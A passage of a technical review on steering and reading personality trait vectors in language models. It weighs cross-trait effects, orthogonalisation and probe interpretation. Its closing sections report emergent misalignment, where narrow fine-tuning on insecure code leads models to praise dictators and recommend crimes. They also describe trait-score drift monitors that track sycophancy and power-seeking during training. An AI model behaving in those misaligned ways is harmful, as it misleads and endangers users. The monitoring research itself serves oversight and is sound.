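Both studies steered along agreeableness and rated extraversion, so their results can be compared directly. In Llama with Löwdin's directions, steering along agreeableness changed extraversion by 2.44, about 0.8 times as much as steering along extraversion did. In *PERSONA*, adding a unit of the compassion vector, which corresponds to agreeableness, raised an extraversion rating of 85 by 0.6 points. Another unit of the outgoing vector would have raised it by 12.7, so the ratio is about 0.05. The studies used different models, but a sixteenfold difference between the ratios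 needs other explanations too.

### Choice of pairs, range and ceilings

Ten vectors form 40 pairs, excluding opposite ends of the same dimension, and the main independence test in *PERSONA* covers only one of them. Calm and dependable would have been a harder pair to test. The unsteered model already scores 96.1 for calm and 93.5 for dependability, so neither rating could rise much, and the test would have to subtract a vector instead of adding one. Subtracting the "calm" vector lowers the calm rating to 54.8, a drop that should be large enough to show whether dependability falls too.

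The agreeableness rating was also near its ceiling. With the outgoing vector added at layer 20, it was already 91.0 before the researchers added any compassion. Across all five layers it ranged from 82.8 to 98.4, so the answers stayed highly agreeable on average, and the experiment couldn't show what happens to extraversion when a model turns hostile. This ceiling also shrank the target effect of 5.3 points, which makes the reported ratio of almost nine to one look less favourable than it might have been. The ceiling on extraversion makes the ratio look more favourable, because it hides part of any increase in that rating. It doesn't hide all of it, since a further unit of the outgoing vector still raised the rating by 12.7 points. For small changes in an agreeable model, compassion's effect on extraversion seems small.

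Bhandari and colleagues steered much more strongly. They used a method from their group's earlier study, *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, which combines a trait's directions from many layers into one direction and adds it at two layers. One layer is fixed for the trait, and the other is chosen for each prompt as the layer where steering changes the model's output most. In that earlier study, steering Llama at both layers gave an average target effect of 2.64, compared with 1.47 for the fixed layer alone. The researchers also looked for the greatest steering strength that kept average fluency at 3.5 out of 5 or better.

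Strong steering can make unequal effects look equal. On a scale from 1 to 5, two ratings can differ by at most 4. If steering would move openness by 10 units and neuroticism by 5 on a scale without limits, both measured differences could be near 4. A cross-trait effect as large as the target effect may therefore mean only that both ratings have reached the ends of their scales. Testing several steering strengths, including weak ones, would show which rating moves first.

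Subtracting the backward rating from the forward rating also hides which direction of steering changed the rating more. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Llama's agreeableness was 4.2 without steering, 4.5 with forward steering and 1.3 with backward steering. Nearly all of the 3.2-point difference came from making the model disagreeable. The two studies thus examined almost separate parts of the agreeableness scale. Compassion may have little effect on extraversion in friendly answers, while hostility changes every trait a judge can rate.

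### Judges that may confuse traits

A judge can also produce cross-trait effects by counting the same feature of an answer towards several traits. The rating instructions in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* list "positive affect" under extraversion and "negative affect" under neuroticism. A more cheerful answer could therefore get a higher extraversion rating and a lower neuroticism rating even if it showed no more sociability and no less worry. Extraversion and neuroticism do move in opposite directions in the table above.

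The questions may make this worse. The 44-item Big Five Inventory has ten items for openness, nine each for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and eight each for extraversion and neuroticism. In the tables of Bhandari and colleagues, nearly all values in the openness rows are multiples of a tenth, those in the conscientiousness and agreeableness rows are multiples of a ninth, and those in the other two are multiples of an eighth. This suggests that each entry averages only eight to ten answers, all to questions about the steered trait. If so, the judge would have rated neuroticism from answers about, for example, artistic interests, which contain little evidence of neuroticism except their tone.

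The entries are also imprecise because they average so few answers. If one answer out of ten moves from 1 to 5, the average rises by 0.4. The neuroticism effect fell by only slightly more than that after orthogonalisation, from 3.5 to 3.0, and the tables have no error bars.

Some of the cross-trait effects are nevertheless visible in the text itself. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* includes a response about writing an essay, generated by a model steered towards low conscientiousness. The response begins with a plan to improvise and ends in distress: "I'll probably fail! Everyone fails at these things!" A judge would be right to rate it as both careless and neurotic. The steering changed both traits, so better rating instructions wouldn't eliminate the change in neuroticism.

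*PERSONA* reports the more thorough check of its judge. Three human experts rated 200 responses without knowing how the researchers had steered the model, and their average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.91 with the judge's. But the check compared ratings only of the trait each response was meant to show, so it didn't test whether the judge mistakes a calm answer for a dependable one, which is the error that matters for cross-trait effects. Researchers could test this by having human writers vary one trait while holding another constant, then checking whether the judge's rating of the constant trait changes.

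### Effects of orthogonalising the directions

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that removing geometric overlap does not guarantee independent behaviour. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) also found that orthogonality alone does not imply independence under intervention. In the workshop comparison of personality frameworks, Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation changed behaviour little.

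But we should expect Löwdin's method to leave some cross-trait effects even in a perfectly linear model, because each new direction still overlaps with the original directions of the other traits, even though the new directions are orthogonal to each other. In the running example, the new honesty direction is (0.95, −0.32, 0). Adding it raises the projection score along the original helpfulness direction by 0.32, compared with 0.6 for the original honesty direction. If the later layers respond to the original helpfulness direction, orthogonalisation has removed only about half of the cross-trait effect.

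The new directions are also close to the old ones, with cosines between 0.83 and 0.94 in Llama, so it isn't surprising that they had similar effects. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* gives the overlaps for directions from the same pipeline before orthogonalisation. Eighteen of the twenty cross-trait effects in the table above have the same sign as the corresponding overlap. The two exceptions are both between extraversion and conscientiousness, whose overlap was only 0.036.

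Leftover overlap can explain the pattern of signs, but not the full size of the effects. The original overlap between openness and neuroticism was −0.479. Considering only these two traits, a linear model predicts that steering along Löwdin's openness direction lowers the neuroticism score by about a quarter as much as it raises the openness score. In the experiment, the neuroticism score fell by as much as the openness score rose. The rest of the effect has to come from the later layers, the ends of the rating scale or the judge.

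The steering method may even have brought back some of the overlap, because it projects the trait directions onto a low-dimensional subspace that the five traits share before adding them to the activations. Five directions can be mutually orthogonal only in a space with at least five dimensions. In the earlier study, the researchers kept enough dimensions to retain over 95% of the variation among the directions, which took only three in Llama. If they also kept three here, the directions added to the activations overlapped again. Measuring the cosines between the projected directions would show whether they did.

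After Gram-Schmidt, steering Llama forwards along the new conscientiousness direction lowered conscientiousness by 3.00, and steering along the new extraversion direction lowered extraversion by 3.13. Bhandari and colleagues think the order of the traits destroyed the meaning of the directions, but sign flips in the software seem a likely and simpler explanation. The cosines between the new and original directions ranged from −1.00 to 0.63, so at least one direction was exactly reversed. Gram-Schmidt by itself never does this, since it leaves the first direction unchanged, but software that computes the same result by QR decomposition often flips signs.

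If we reverse the conscientiousness direction to correct for this, it raises conscientiousness by 3.00, lowers extraversion by 2.33, and changes the other three traits by at most 0.22. Löwdin's conscientiousness direction changed those three by 1.44 to 2.56. Across the table for Llama, the average cross-trait effect was 1.6 with Gram-Schmidt and 2.2 with Löwdin. Orthogonalisation can therefore make some difference to behaviour, at least in this model. In Ministral, the averages were 1.6 and 1.7, so Gram-Schmidt had almost no advantage.

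A "soft" version of Löwdin's method gave almost the same results as the full one in both models. This similarity is not very informative, because the two versions produced nearly identical directions. The soft version was meant to leave some overlap between directions, but the reported cosines after it were practically zero.

The two studies from this group differ on how much orthogonalising the trait directions weakens steering. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports that strict orthogonality caused a "substantial drop in steering efficacy", without giving figures. The researchers suggest that some traits share components that the model needs to produce coherent text, and that removing these pushes the activations outside their usual range. They therefore removed overlap only between pairs with a cosine above 0.5. In the later study, Löwdin's method preserved the target effects,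 which changed by at most 0.4 in Llama and 0.6 in Ministral. A harsher procedure may explain the earlier drop, because the researchers mention that their orthogonalised directions retained little of the original traits. Löwdin's method keeps the directions as close to the originals as possible.

The later study reports a loss of fluency instead. Under forward and backward steering, Llama's fluency ratings for extraversion were 4.9 and 4.3 before orthogonalisation, and 3.8 and 3.6 afterwards. For openness, they fell from 5.0 and 3.8 to about 4.4 and 2.8. However, the ratings before orthogonalisation come from the earlier study, where steering along openness changed openness by only 1.2, compared with 3.1 in the later study's baseline. Stronger steering alone could therefore explain the loss of fluency for openness. The comparison is fairer for extraversion, where the target effect was 3.0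 in both studies.

### Steering two traits at once

People who want to set several traits together need to know how the vectors combine. Ma and colleagues have a theorem about adding two persona vectors. They keep the coefficient of the first vector at 1, vary the coefficient λ of the second, and ask when both traits are strong. If the vectors' overlap is zero or positive, a large enough λ works. If it is negative, they claim "an inherent trade-off", because no value of λ works.

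The result depends on keeping the first coefficient at 1. Suppose that both vectors have length 1, that their overlap is g, and that either trait appears strongly once its projection score has risen by 1. Adding v₁ + λv₂ then raises the two scores by

1 + λg for the first trait, and
g + λ for the second.

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, agreeableness and neuroticism have an overlap of −0.554. Raising neuroticism by 1 therefore requires λ = 1.554. At that strength, the second vector cancels most of the first vector's effect on agreeableness, which rises by only 1 − 0.554 × 1.554 = 0.14.

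The remedy is to increase both coefficients. If each is x, both scores rise by x(1 + g), so both targets are met with

x = 1 / (1 + g).

For agreeableness and neuroticism, this gives a coefficient of 2.24 for each direction, and 2.24 × (1 − 0.554) = 1. In the linear model, there is no trade-off between raising the two scores as long as the overlap is above −1. The formula is a special case of a rule from the joint fit. Adding a combination of directions with coefficients c changes the projection scores by Gc, so the coefficients that produce a list of desired changes t are G⁻¹t. To change only one trait's score, the rule gives a multiple of that trait's unique-effect vector.

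Opposing vectors require larger pushes to combine. The combined vector has length 1.41 for two orthogonal traits and 2.12 for agreeableness and neuroticism. For an overlap of −0.95, it has length 6.3, with coefficients of 20. Ma and colleagues assume that scores respond linearly only to small pushes, with an error that can grow as the square of the push. Two traits with a strongly negative overlap may therefore be impossible to combine in practice, but the overlap at which this happens depends on how far the linear range extends in a particular model. The theorem's sharp division between positive and negative overlaps is misleading, because an overlap of −0.01 would reduce the first trait's increase by only about 1%, even with its coefficient fixed at 1.

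The experiments in that paper measure single traits, so they don't test the theorem. *PERSONA* does combine vectors. When the researchers added the "inventive" and "nervous" vectors, the inventive rating was 87.9 and the nervous rating 44.8, close to the 88.4 and 45.6 they got with each vector alone. The effects on carelessness, which neither vector targets, were also additive. Its rating started at 2.8 and rose by 0.7 with the first vector and by 7.7 with the second. With both, it reached 11.2, which is exactly the starting rating plus the two increases.

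Additive side effects are easier to handle than unpredictable ones because a user can estimate them in advance and correct for them. But other results in the same paper suggest that the effects aren't always additive. Subtracting the compassionate vector alone lowered the agreeableness rating by 19.0 points, from 90.8 to 71.8. With the outgoing vector also present, subtracting the compassionate vector lowered the rating by only 5.7 points, from 91.0 to 85.3. If both experiments used the same questions, outgoing steering removed more than two thirds of the effect. Adding the outgoing vector alone left agreeableness almost unchanged, so that test would not have revealed the interaction. A full test of independence therefore has to vary traits in combination as well as one at a time.

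### Raised components that hardly change behaviour

Steering changes the projection score by a known amount at the steered layer, but the same change affects behaviour far more for some traits than for others. The following ratings from *PERSONA* show how Qwen2.5-7B responded to different multiples of each trait's own vector.

| Trait | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
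| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

Dependability couldn't rise because it was already near the top. Self-interest had plenty of room to rise, but adding twice its vector raised the rating by only 13 points, whereas adding the careless vector once raised carelessness by 81. *PERSONA* attributes the weak response to safety training that resists antisocial traits. This is plausible, but on a different benchmark the same method gave Llama 3 8B an average rating of 4.75 out of 5 for antagonism, the corresponding end of agreeableness. The resistance may be specific to Qwen, or the questions in the first test may have given the model few chances to act selfishly.

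Neuroticism in Ministral is a similar case. Bhandari and colleagues found that steering along the unmodified neuroticism direction changed neuroticism by 0.7 points, while steering along the version with overlap removed by Löwdin's method changed it by only about 0.1. The same steering changed it by more than 3 points in Llama. Since removing the overlap didn't help, interference from the other four directions is unlikely to explain the weak effect in Ministral.

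Even for a trait that responds strongly to steering, the projection score does not determine the behaviour. The nervous and careless vectors have a cosine of 0.601, so if their lengths are similar, adding the nervous vector twice moves the activation about 1.2 vector lengths along the careless direction. Adding the careless vector once moves it only one length, yet this raised carelessness to 83.8, while adding the nervous vector twice raised it only to 18.2.

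The joint coefficient predicted the effect of steering better in this case. Adding the nervous vector leaves the joint coefficient for carelessness unchanged, which predicts no change in behaviour, while the projection score suggests a rise of at least 81 points. The observed rise was 15.4 points, closer to the joint coefficient's prediction. The results for openness and neuroticism in Llama count against the joint coefficient, because it predicts no cross-trait effect there and the observed one was as large as the target effect. Neither kind of score can replace directly measuring how steering changes the model's answers.

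## What a trait score is evidence of

Suppose a model's reply to a customer gets an unusually high sycophancy score. People use such a score to support at least four different claims, most of which need evidence beyond the score.

| Interpretation | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | The activation lies further than usual towards the sycophantic extraction examples | The score and a baseline |
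| Presence | The reply is sycophantic | Agreement between scores and independent ratings on new text |
| Disposition | The model tends to be sycophantic | Scores and behaviour on many ordinary prompts that don't ask for the trait |
| Cause | The activation's component along the direction makes the model flatter the customer | Experiments that change the component and then measure behaviour |

The claims are ordered only roughly from weakest to strongest, because steering can make a model flatter users even if it never does so on its own.

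### Four interpretations of a high score

Given a baseline, a projection score is enough to show that an activation resembles the extraction examples, but only along the trait direction. The activation may differ from every one of those examples in all other respects.

To say that a trait is present in a reply is to make a claim about the text. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function of the text alone, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it. If sycophancy is a feature in this sense, people can check its score by reading the reply. The check needs new text and raters who don't know the scores, and it should include hard cases. "My colleagues flatter the boss all day" mentions sycophancy without showing it, while a reply that quietly drops a correct objection shows sycophancy without mentioning it. If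 the first scores higher than the second, the direction probably represents the topic of sycophancy rather than the trait.

A text can also show a trait that the model doesn't normally have, because the prompt asked for it. Evidence of a disposition therefore has to come from prompts that neither ask for the trait nor rule it out. Ma and colleagues, for example, treat activations under a neutral prompt as a measure of the model's own personality. *The Assistant Axis* compares each model's default activation with 240 trait vectors and uses the closest matches to describe Gemma's default persona as emotionally regulated and systematic, and Llama's as socially intelligent and warm.

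These are reasonable hypotheses about how the models behave. One could test them by scoring several models for calm and checking whether the higher-scoring models also stay calmer in conversations not used for scoring. Even then, the result would apply only to similar conversations. *The Assistant Axis* reports that emotional disclosures by users, and questions about the model's own workings, reliably moved models away from their default persona.

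Showing that a trait direction affects behaviour requires an intervention, such as steering the model along that direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* tests each of its trait directions at six strengths, including zero, and classifies how the behaviour responds. A steady rise in the behaviour over several strengths is harder to dismiss as chance than a single before-and-after difference. A higher trait score alone is not enough, because steering sometimes raises the score but hardly changes behaviour.

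Steering also adds components that the model might never produce by itself. Reducing a component when it is naturally high gives stronger evidence of whether it affects the model's ordinary behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* did this for its main direction, which runs from role-playing to the default Assistant persona. Keeping activations within their normal range along that direction reduced harmful and bizarre replies without reducing the models' capabilities.

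### Reading directions and representing directions

As the joint coefficients showed, the best vector for reading a trait can differ from the vector that represents it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the difference with two measurement channels, such as two electrodes on the scalp. Channel 1 records the brain signal of interest plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the distractor. With a trait in place of the brain signal, an activation of two numbers would be

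(trait + distractor, distractor).

The best way to read the trait is to subtract the second number from the first, so the *reading direction* is (1, −1). The second number gets as large a weight as the first, although it contains nothing about the trait, because subtracting it cancels the distractor. When the trait gets stronger, the activation moves along (1, 0), the *representing direction*, which is 45 degrees from the reading direction. Haufe and colleagues call the reading direction a *filter* and the representing direction a *pattern*.

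They also show that, for a single score, multiplying the covariance matrix of the activations by the reading direction gives the representing direction, up to a scale factor. If the trait has variance 1 and the distractor has an independent variance of 9, the covariance matrix has rows (10, 9) and (9, 9). Multiplying it by the reading direction (1, −1) gives the representing direction (1, 0). Each entry of the result is the covariance between one number in the activation and the score.

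The difference of means is a representing direction if the two sets of responses differ only in the trait. Most persona-vector studies use it to read traits, which leaves the distractor in the score. In the example, the projection score along (1, 0) is trait + distractor. The distractor accounts for nine tenths of this score's variance. Its correlation with the trait is 0.32, compared with 1 for the score along (1, −1).

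The improvement can be smaller. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two conditions differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone.

Regression and discriminant analysis produce reading directions instead. Frising and Balcells' directions come from regression, so small overlaps between them show that the weights for different traits differ, but don't show that the model represents the traits along nearly orthogonal directions. Converting the weights with the covariance matrix before comparing them would make the overlaps more meaningful.

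As with unique-effect vectors, steering along a reading direction can have side effects. Adding (1, −1) to the activation above raises the trait by 2 and lowers the distractor by 1, whereas adding (1, 0) raises only the trait, by 1. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* accordingly uses the reading direction to find where in an image a concept is present and the representing direction to test how the concept affects the network's output. To estimate how much a concept contributed to a single prediction, it multiplies the amount read by the output's sensitivity along the representing direction.

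### Correlated features and long reading vectors

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, draw the same distinction for pairs of statements that differ in one feature, such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green". Moving an activation along the direction t would take it from one statement of the pair to the other. The direction n is perpendicular to the boundary that best separates true statements from false ones. The two directions coincide if the feature is unrelated to everything else that varies, but they can differ if the model represents another feature at an oblique angle to t.

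The honesty and helpfulness directions used earlier show why. Without their third number, they are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose an honest text has activation (1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8) and its dishonest counterpart has −(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8), where b is the amount of helpfulness in both. The two activations differ only along t = (1, 0), but their scores along t are 1 + 0.6b and −1 + 0.6b, so the dishonest text also gets a positive score when b is above 1.67. The direction n = (0.8, −0.6), the rescaled unique-effect vector for honesty, gives scores of 0.8 and −0.8 for any b.

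Schouten and Bloem hoped to find t and n separately from the same data, but both of their formulations force t and n to be equal. They leave finding a method that separates them to future work.

Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's reading and representing directions can be almost orthogonal. Their construction uses a large set of nearly orthogonal unit vectors, one for each feature and two extra ones, p and q. Each feature's representing vector is its own unit vector plus a multiple of p, and its reading vector is its own unit vector plus the same multiple of q. With a multiple of 3, the dot product of a feature's two vectors is about 1, so the reading is accurate. The dot product of its reading vector with any other feature's representing vector is about 0, so other features hardly interfere as long as only a few are active at once. But each vector has length √10, so the cosine between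 a feature's reading and representing vectors is only about 0.1, while the cosine between any two features' representing vectors is about 0.9.

Overlap between trait directions therefore doesn't prove that the model confuses the traits. Garg and colleagues think the same distinction clears up a confusion about sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many features. Each feature has two vectors, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activation, and people have wondered which is the true one.

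A second proposition limits the angle between a feature's direction and its reading vector. Accurate reading requires their dot product to be about 1, so their cosine is about 1 divided by the product of their lengths. If neither vector is longer than 1, the two must point in nearly the same direction, and different features must have nearly orthogonal directions. In the running example, the honesty direction has length 1 and its reading vector, (1, −0.75, 0), has length 1.25, so their cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

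If the representing vector has length 1, a cosine of 0.1 requires a reading vector of length 10, which multiplies the noise variance by 100. The added noise may keep the two directions fairly close in trained networks. The propositions establish only what is mathematically possible, so the angle in a particular language model has to be measured.

### Unique and shared contributions

Even a perfect measurement of one trait does not show how much of the variation in activations belongs to that trait and how much belongs to traits correlated with it. Suppose raters score many responses for honesty and helpfulness, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose also that a component of the activations has a correlation of 0.8 with honesty and 0.48 with helpfulness. Since 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, the correlation with honesty is enough to explain the correlation with helpfulness. Together, the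 ratings explain 64% of the component's variance, but this 64% can be divided between the two traits in several ways.

| Method | Honesty | Helpfulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rating on its own | 64% | 23% | 87% |
| Unique contributions (partial R²) | 41% | 0% | 41% |
| Average over both orders (Shapley values) | 52% | 12% | 64% |
| Shared part to the stronger rating | 64% | 0% | 64% |

Honesty's unique contribution is the drop in fit when we leave honesty out, 64 − 23 = 41%. The remaining 23% is shared, and any way of dividing it is a convention, as with Löwdin weights.

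*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) uses the convention in the last row to audit image networks for shortcuts, such as recognising a disease from the type of scanner. ICON first finds the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of a layer's numbers that have the largest covariance. It removes both and repeats the search until a new pair adds very little. It then divides each pair's explained variance among the concepts, starting with the one with the largest weight. This gives the percentage of variance that each concept explains and the percentage that none of them explains. ICON needs a collection of labelled examples and describes how activations vary across it, whereas a joint fit decomposes one activation into directions.

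The first test used 90 networks trained on simulated images. The researchers created 100 concepts, of which only 15 influenced the images, and measured the share of importance each method assigned to the irrelevant concepts. ICON's share was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. For the single output number, partial R² did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes (classifiers or regressions that predict a concept from activations) and by a factor of at most 1.2 with ICON.

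However, this simulation favours ICON's convention of giving the shared part to the stronger concept. The concepts that influence the images are independent, so when an irrelevant concept is correlated with a relevant one, this convention is usually right. But honesty and helpfulness may both affect a model's activations and be correlated, in which case ICON would tend to give too little to the weaker trait.

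A second test used networks that classify skin lesions. The researchers inserted an artificial microscope lens into some of the melanoma images. A network trained without the altered images could not have learned to rely on the lens, and ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in its last two layers, even when the lens and melanoma were correlated at 0.94 in the test images. A linear probe assigned it up to 12%. For a network trained with the lens in 90% of the melanoma images, ICON assigned the lens 43% of the importance at the output.

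In the early layers, the lens was present both in the network that had never seen it in training and in one that had learned to use it, but it persisted to the output only in the second. A probe on an early layer could therefore correctly detect the lens in a network that doesn't use it. A trait score from a middle layer of a language model may likewise detect information that the model doesn't use.

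Rane and colleagues then audited a network that predicts binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. Using ICON, they attributed its output mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This drop is better evidence that the network used sex as a shortcut than the ICON decomposition is. The researchers recommend such follow-up tests because ICON is only observational. ICON also assumes that concepts have linear effects, and like a joint fit, it can't identify a trait missing from the list.

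The researchers did not test language models. Applying the method to traits would require rating a few hundred responses for every trait, including nuisance properties such as length and formality. That seems feasible with a judge model, although a judge that confuses two traits would create some of the correlation that ICON then has to divide.

### How much of the activation persona directions cover

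*The Assistant Axis* measured how much of the variance in activations lies along persona directions. The researchers had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions in 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then computed the principal components of these averages, the orthogonal directions along which the roles differ most. It took 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, to explain 70% of the variance among the roles. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. The researchers think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

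The components behind these percentages summarise hundreds of roles and are not directions for single traits, so the percentages don't apply to a list of seven or ten traits. How impressive a percentage is also depends on how many components it includes. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, 19 random directions would cover about 0.4% of the variance on average, and 400 would cover about 8%.

Components computed from role averages can explain variation that personas don't cause. A pirate and a consultant differ in vocabulary and sentence length as well as in character, and ordinary replies differ in these ways too. One could repeat the analysis with averages for 275 topics instead of roles. If the topic components explained a similar share of the variance, the share explained by the role components would be little evidence about personas in particular.

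### The trait's name as a hypothesis

Researchers name a direction after the trait in their prompts, and the name can be wrong. Schouten and Bloem found a clear example in Llama 2 7B while studying ways to find a truth direction without labelled answers. One of their datasets asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third, and pairs each question with both possible answers. The direction with the strongest contrast between the answers should have separated right answers from wrong ones, but it did so with only 53% accuracy, which is about chance.

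The most extreme examples showed that the direction tracked sentiment. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the continuation "His guests went hungry" was at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The direction with the second-strongest contrast identified the right answer 70% of the time, so "truth" was a better name for it than for the sentiment direction.

Their method also helps detect this problem because it ranks directions by how strongly they contrast the two halves of each pair. One direction stood out for the product reviews, but two stood out for the cause-and-effect questions, which suggests that those pairs differed in more than one respect. A persona-vector study could run a similar check on the differences between its positive and negative responses.

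*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses two other controls for steering, which replace the persona vector with either a random direction or a difference of means computed from shuffled labels. The researchers tested each control three times at five training checkpoints of OLMo-3, for four traits, with the same layer and strength as the real vector. The controls for evil never made the judge rate the text as more malicious. For sycophancy, the real vector raised the rating by 42.5 points, while the controls lowered it in 8 of 10 cases.

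Sycophancy fell in the controls, so they are not quite the clean nulls the paper calls them. The fall suggests that disturbing the model in almost any direction makes its answers less flattering. If so, comparing the real vector with an unsteered model would understate the vector's effect.

The same controls would work for reading traits from activations. If directions extracted with shuffled labels separated new honest and dishonest responses nearly as well as the honesty direction, the honesty score would be weak evidence of honesty. But these controls only rule out chance. If the honest responses in the extraction data were also longer, a direction that represents only length would easily outperform random and shuffled directions.

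Checking that a direction measures the trait it is named after requires testing other explanations for its scores. One way is to extract directions for length, politeness and approval the same way and check whether they predict the honesty ratings equally well. Another is to include a *placebo trait* that should have no connection with the outcome, like the day of the week in Shou and Guan's study of jealousy. A pirate persona would be a useful placebo for cruelty. The strongest component in *The Assistant Axis* separates theatrical roles from assistant-like ones, and a similar analysis of its 240 traits put flippant, mercurial and bitter at one end and conscientious, methodical and calm at the other. A "bitter" direction may therefore partly measure how far the model has moved from its usual persona. If cheerful pirates also scored high on bitterness, that would be the likely reason.

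The most common check is to use held-out prompts, but how much this tests depends on how they differ from the prompts used for extraction. *PERSONA* steers on questions held back from extraction, which shows that the vectors work beyond the original questions. But the trait descriptions and the rating rubric stay the same, so any mistake in them affects both sets of questions. A harder test would use prompts by another author, real conversations, or a different definition of the trait.

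The overlap between "nervous" and "careless" shows what such a test might uncover. *PERSONA* suggests that text often describes anxiety alongside reduced attention or motor control. If so, a calm account of a patient with trembling hands might get a high nervousness score, and extraction questions about feelings would never reveal it.

### Prediction without causation

A score can be useful for prediction even if it isn't a cause or has the wrong name. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who must know where a brain function is located before cutting, with a brain-computer interface that lets a paralysed patient communicate. The interface only has to identify the patient's mental state accurately, so there is no reason to expect its weights to show where that state comes from. Similarly, a developer who wants to edit a model's honesty needs causal evidence, while one choosing replies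 for human review needs a score that is higher for dishonest replies than for honest ones.

By that standard, the skin-lesion probe was correct, because the microscope lens it detected was in the images. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the network used the lens in its diagnosis. Much criticism of trait scores is likewise aimed at causal conclusions. A high correlation between a trait score and later misalignment, for example, would be valuable even if nobody knew why it existed.

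But a predictive score depends on relationships that can change. In the two-channel example, the weights (1, −1) work because both numbers contain the distractor at equal strength. If further training halves the distractor in the second number, the score becomes the trait plus half the distractor, and its correlation with the trait falls from 1 to 0.55. Nobody could detect this change from the score alone, so anyone using it for prediction has to keep comparing it with the model's behaviour, especially after training.

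## Monitoring models with several trait scores

Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can change the relationships that a trait score depends on. It can also change the model's behaviour on subjects far from those in the dataset. Tracking several trait scores during training may reveal such a change with less computation than questioning the model every few steps.

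### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models on code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 6,000 such examples can lead a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent seems to matter more than the code. The measured rate depends on the questions, as Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48.

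One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already has. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors predict the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues used these vectors to identify training data that would bring out a persona.

Nadaf tested the explanation on Qwen2.5-14B by extracting a few persona directions before any fine-tuning. The model processed the same text after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and after one describing a careful speaker, so differences in length or vocabulary could not affect the result. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Removing them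 also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which makes the drop to 0% weaker evidence. Still, the two results together are a good reason to monitor fine-tuning with directions from the original model.

### Drift vectors

Nghiem and colleagues do this with seven trait directions. Every ten training steps, they save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model at that point, and run it on 115 neutral prompts, such as questions about music or loneliness. They average the activations at the last token of each prompt and compute the seven projection scores. The *drift vector* is the list of changes in these scores since the start of training.

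Suppose the original model's average activation has length 100 and scores 5 for honesty and −2 for sycophancy, and a later checkpoint scores 2 for honesty and 1 for sycophancy. The drift is (−3, +3), or (−0.03, +0.03) after dividing by the length of the original activation. Dividing by length makes drift comparable between the models, because their activation lengths differ by a factor of about 80.

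The main experiments fine-tune four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights without changing the original ones. The four calibration datasets contain insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths problems, and a mixture in which the assistant complies with some harmful requests. Training each model on each dataset with three random seeds gives 48 runs. The 36 test runs, with 468 checkpoints, use three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations.

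To find out which checkpoints are misaligned, the researchers ask each one 72 questions and have GPT-4o rate the answers. They call a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers are misaligned. If all 72 answers are usable, the threshold is five misaligned answers, so a single answer can change the label.

### The main axis of drift

The first principal component of the 48 final drift vectors (the main axis) explains 78.6% of their variance. Its weights are 0.60 for harmlessness, 0.52 for helpfulness, 0.30 for honesty, 0.21 for corrigibility, about −0.2 for sycophancy, and −0.31 for both power-seeking and confidence. The calibration runs moved in the negative direction along this axis, mainly towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking.

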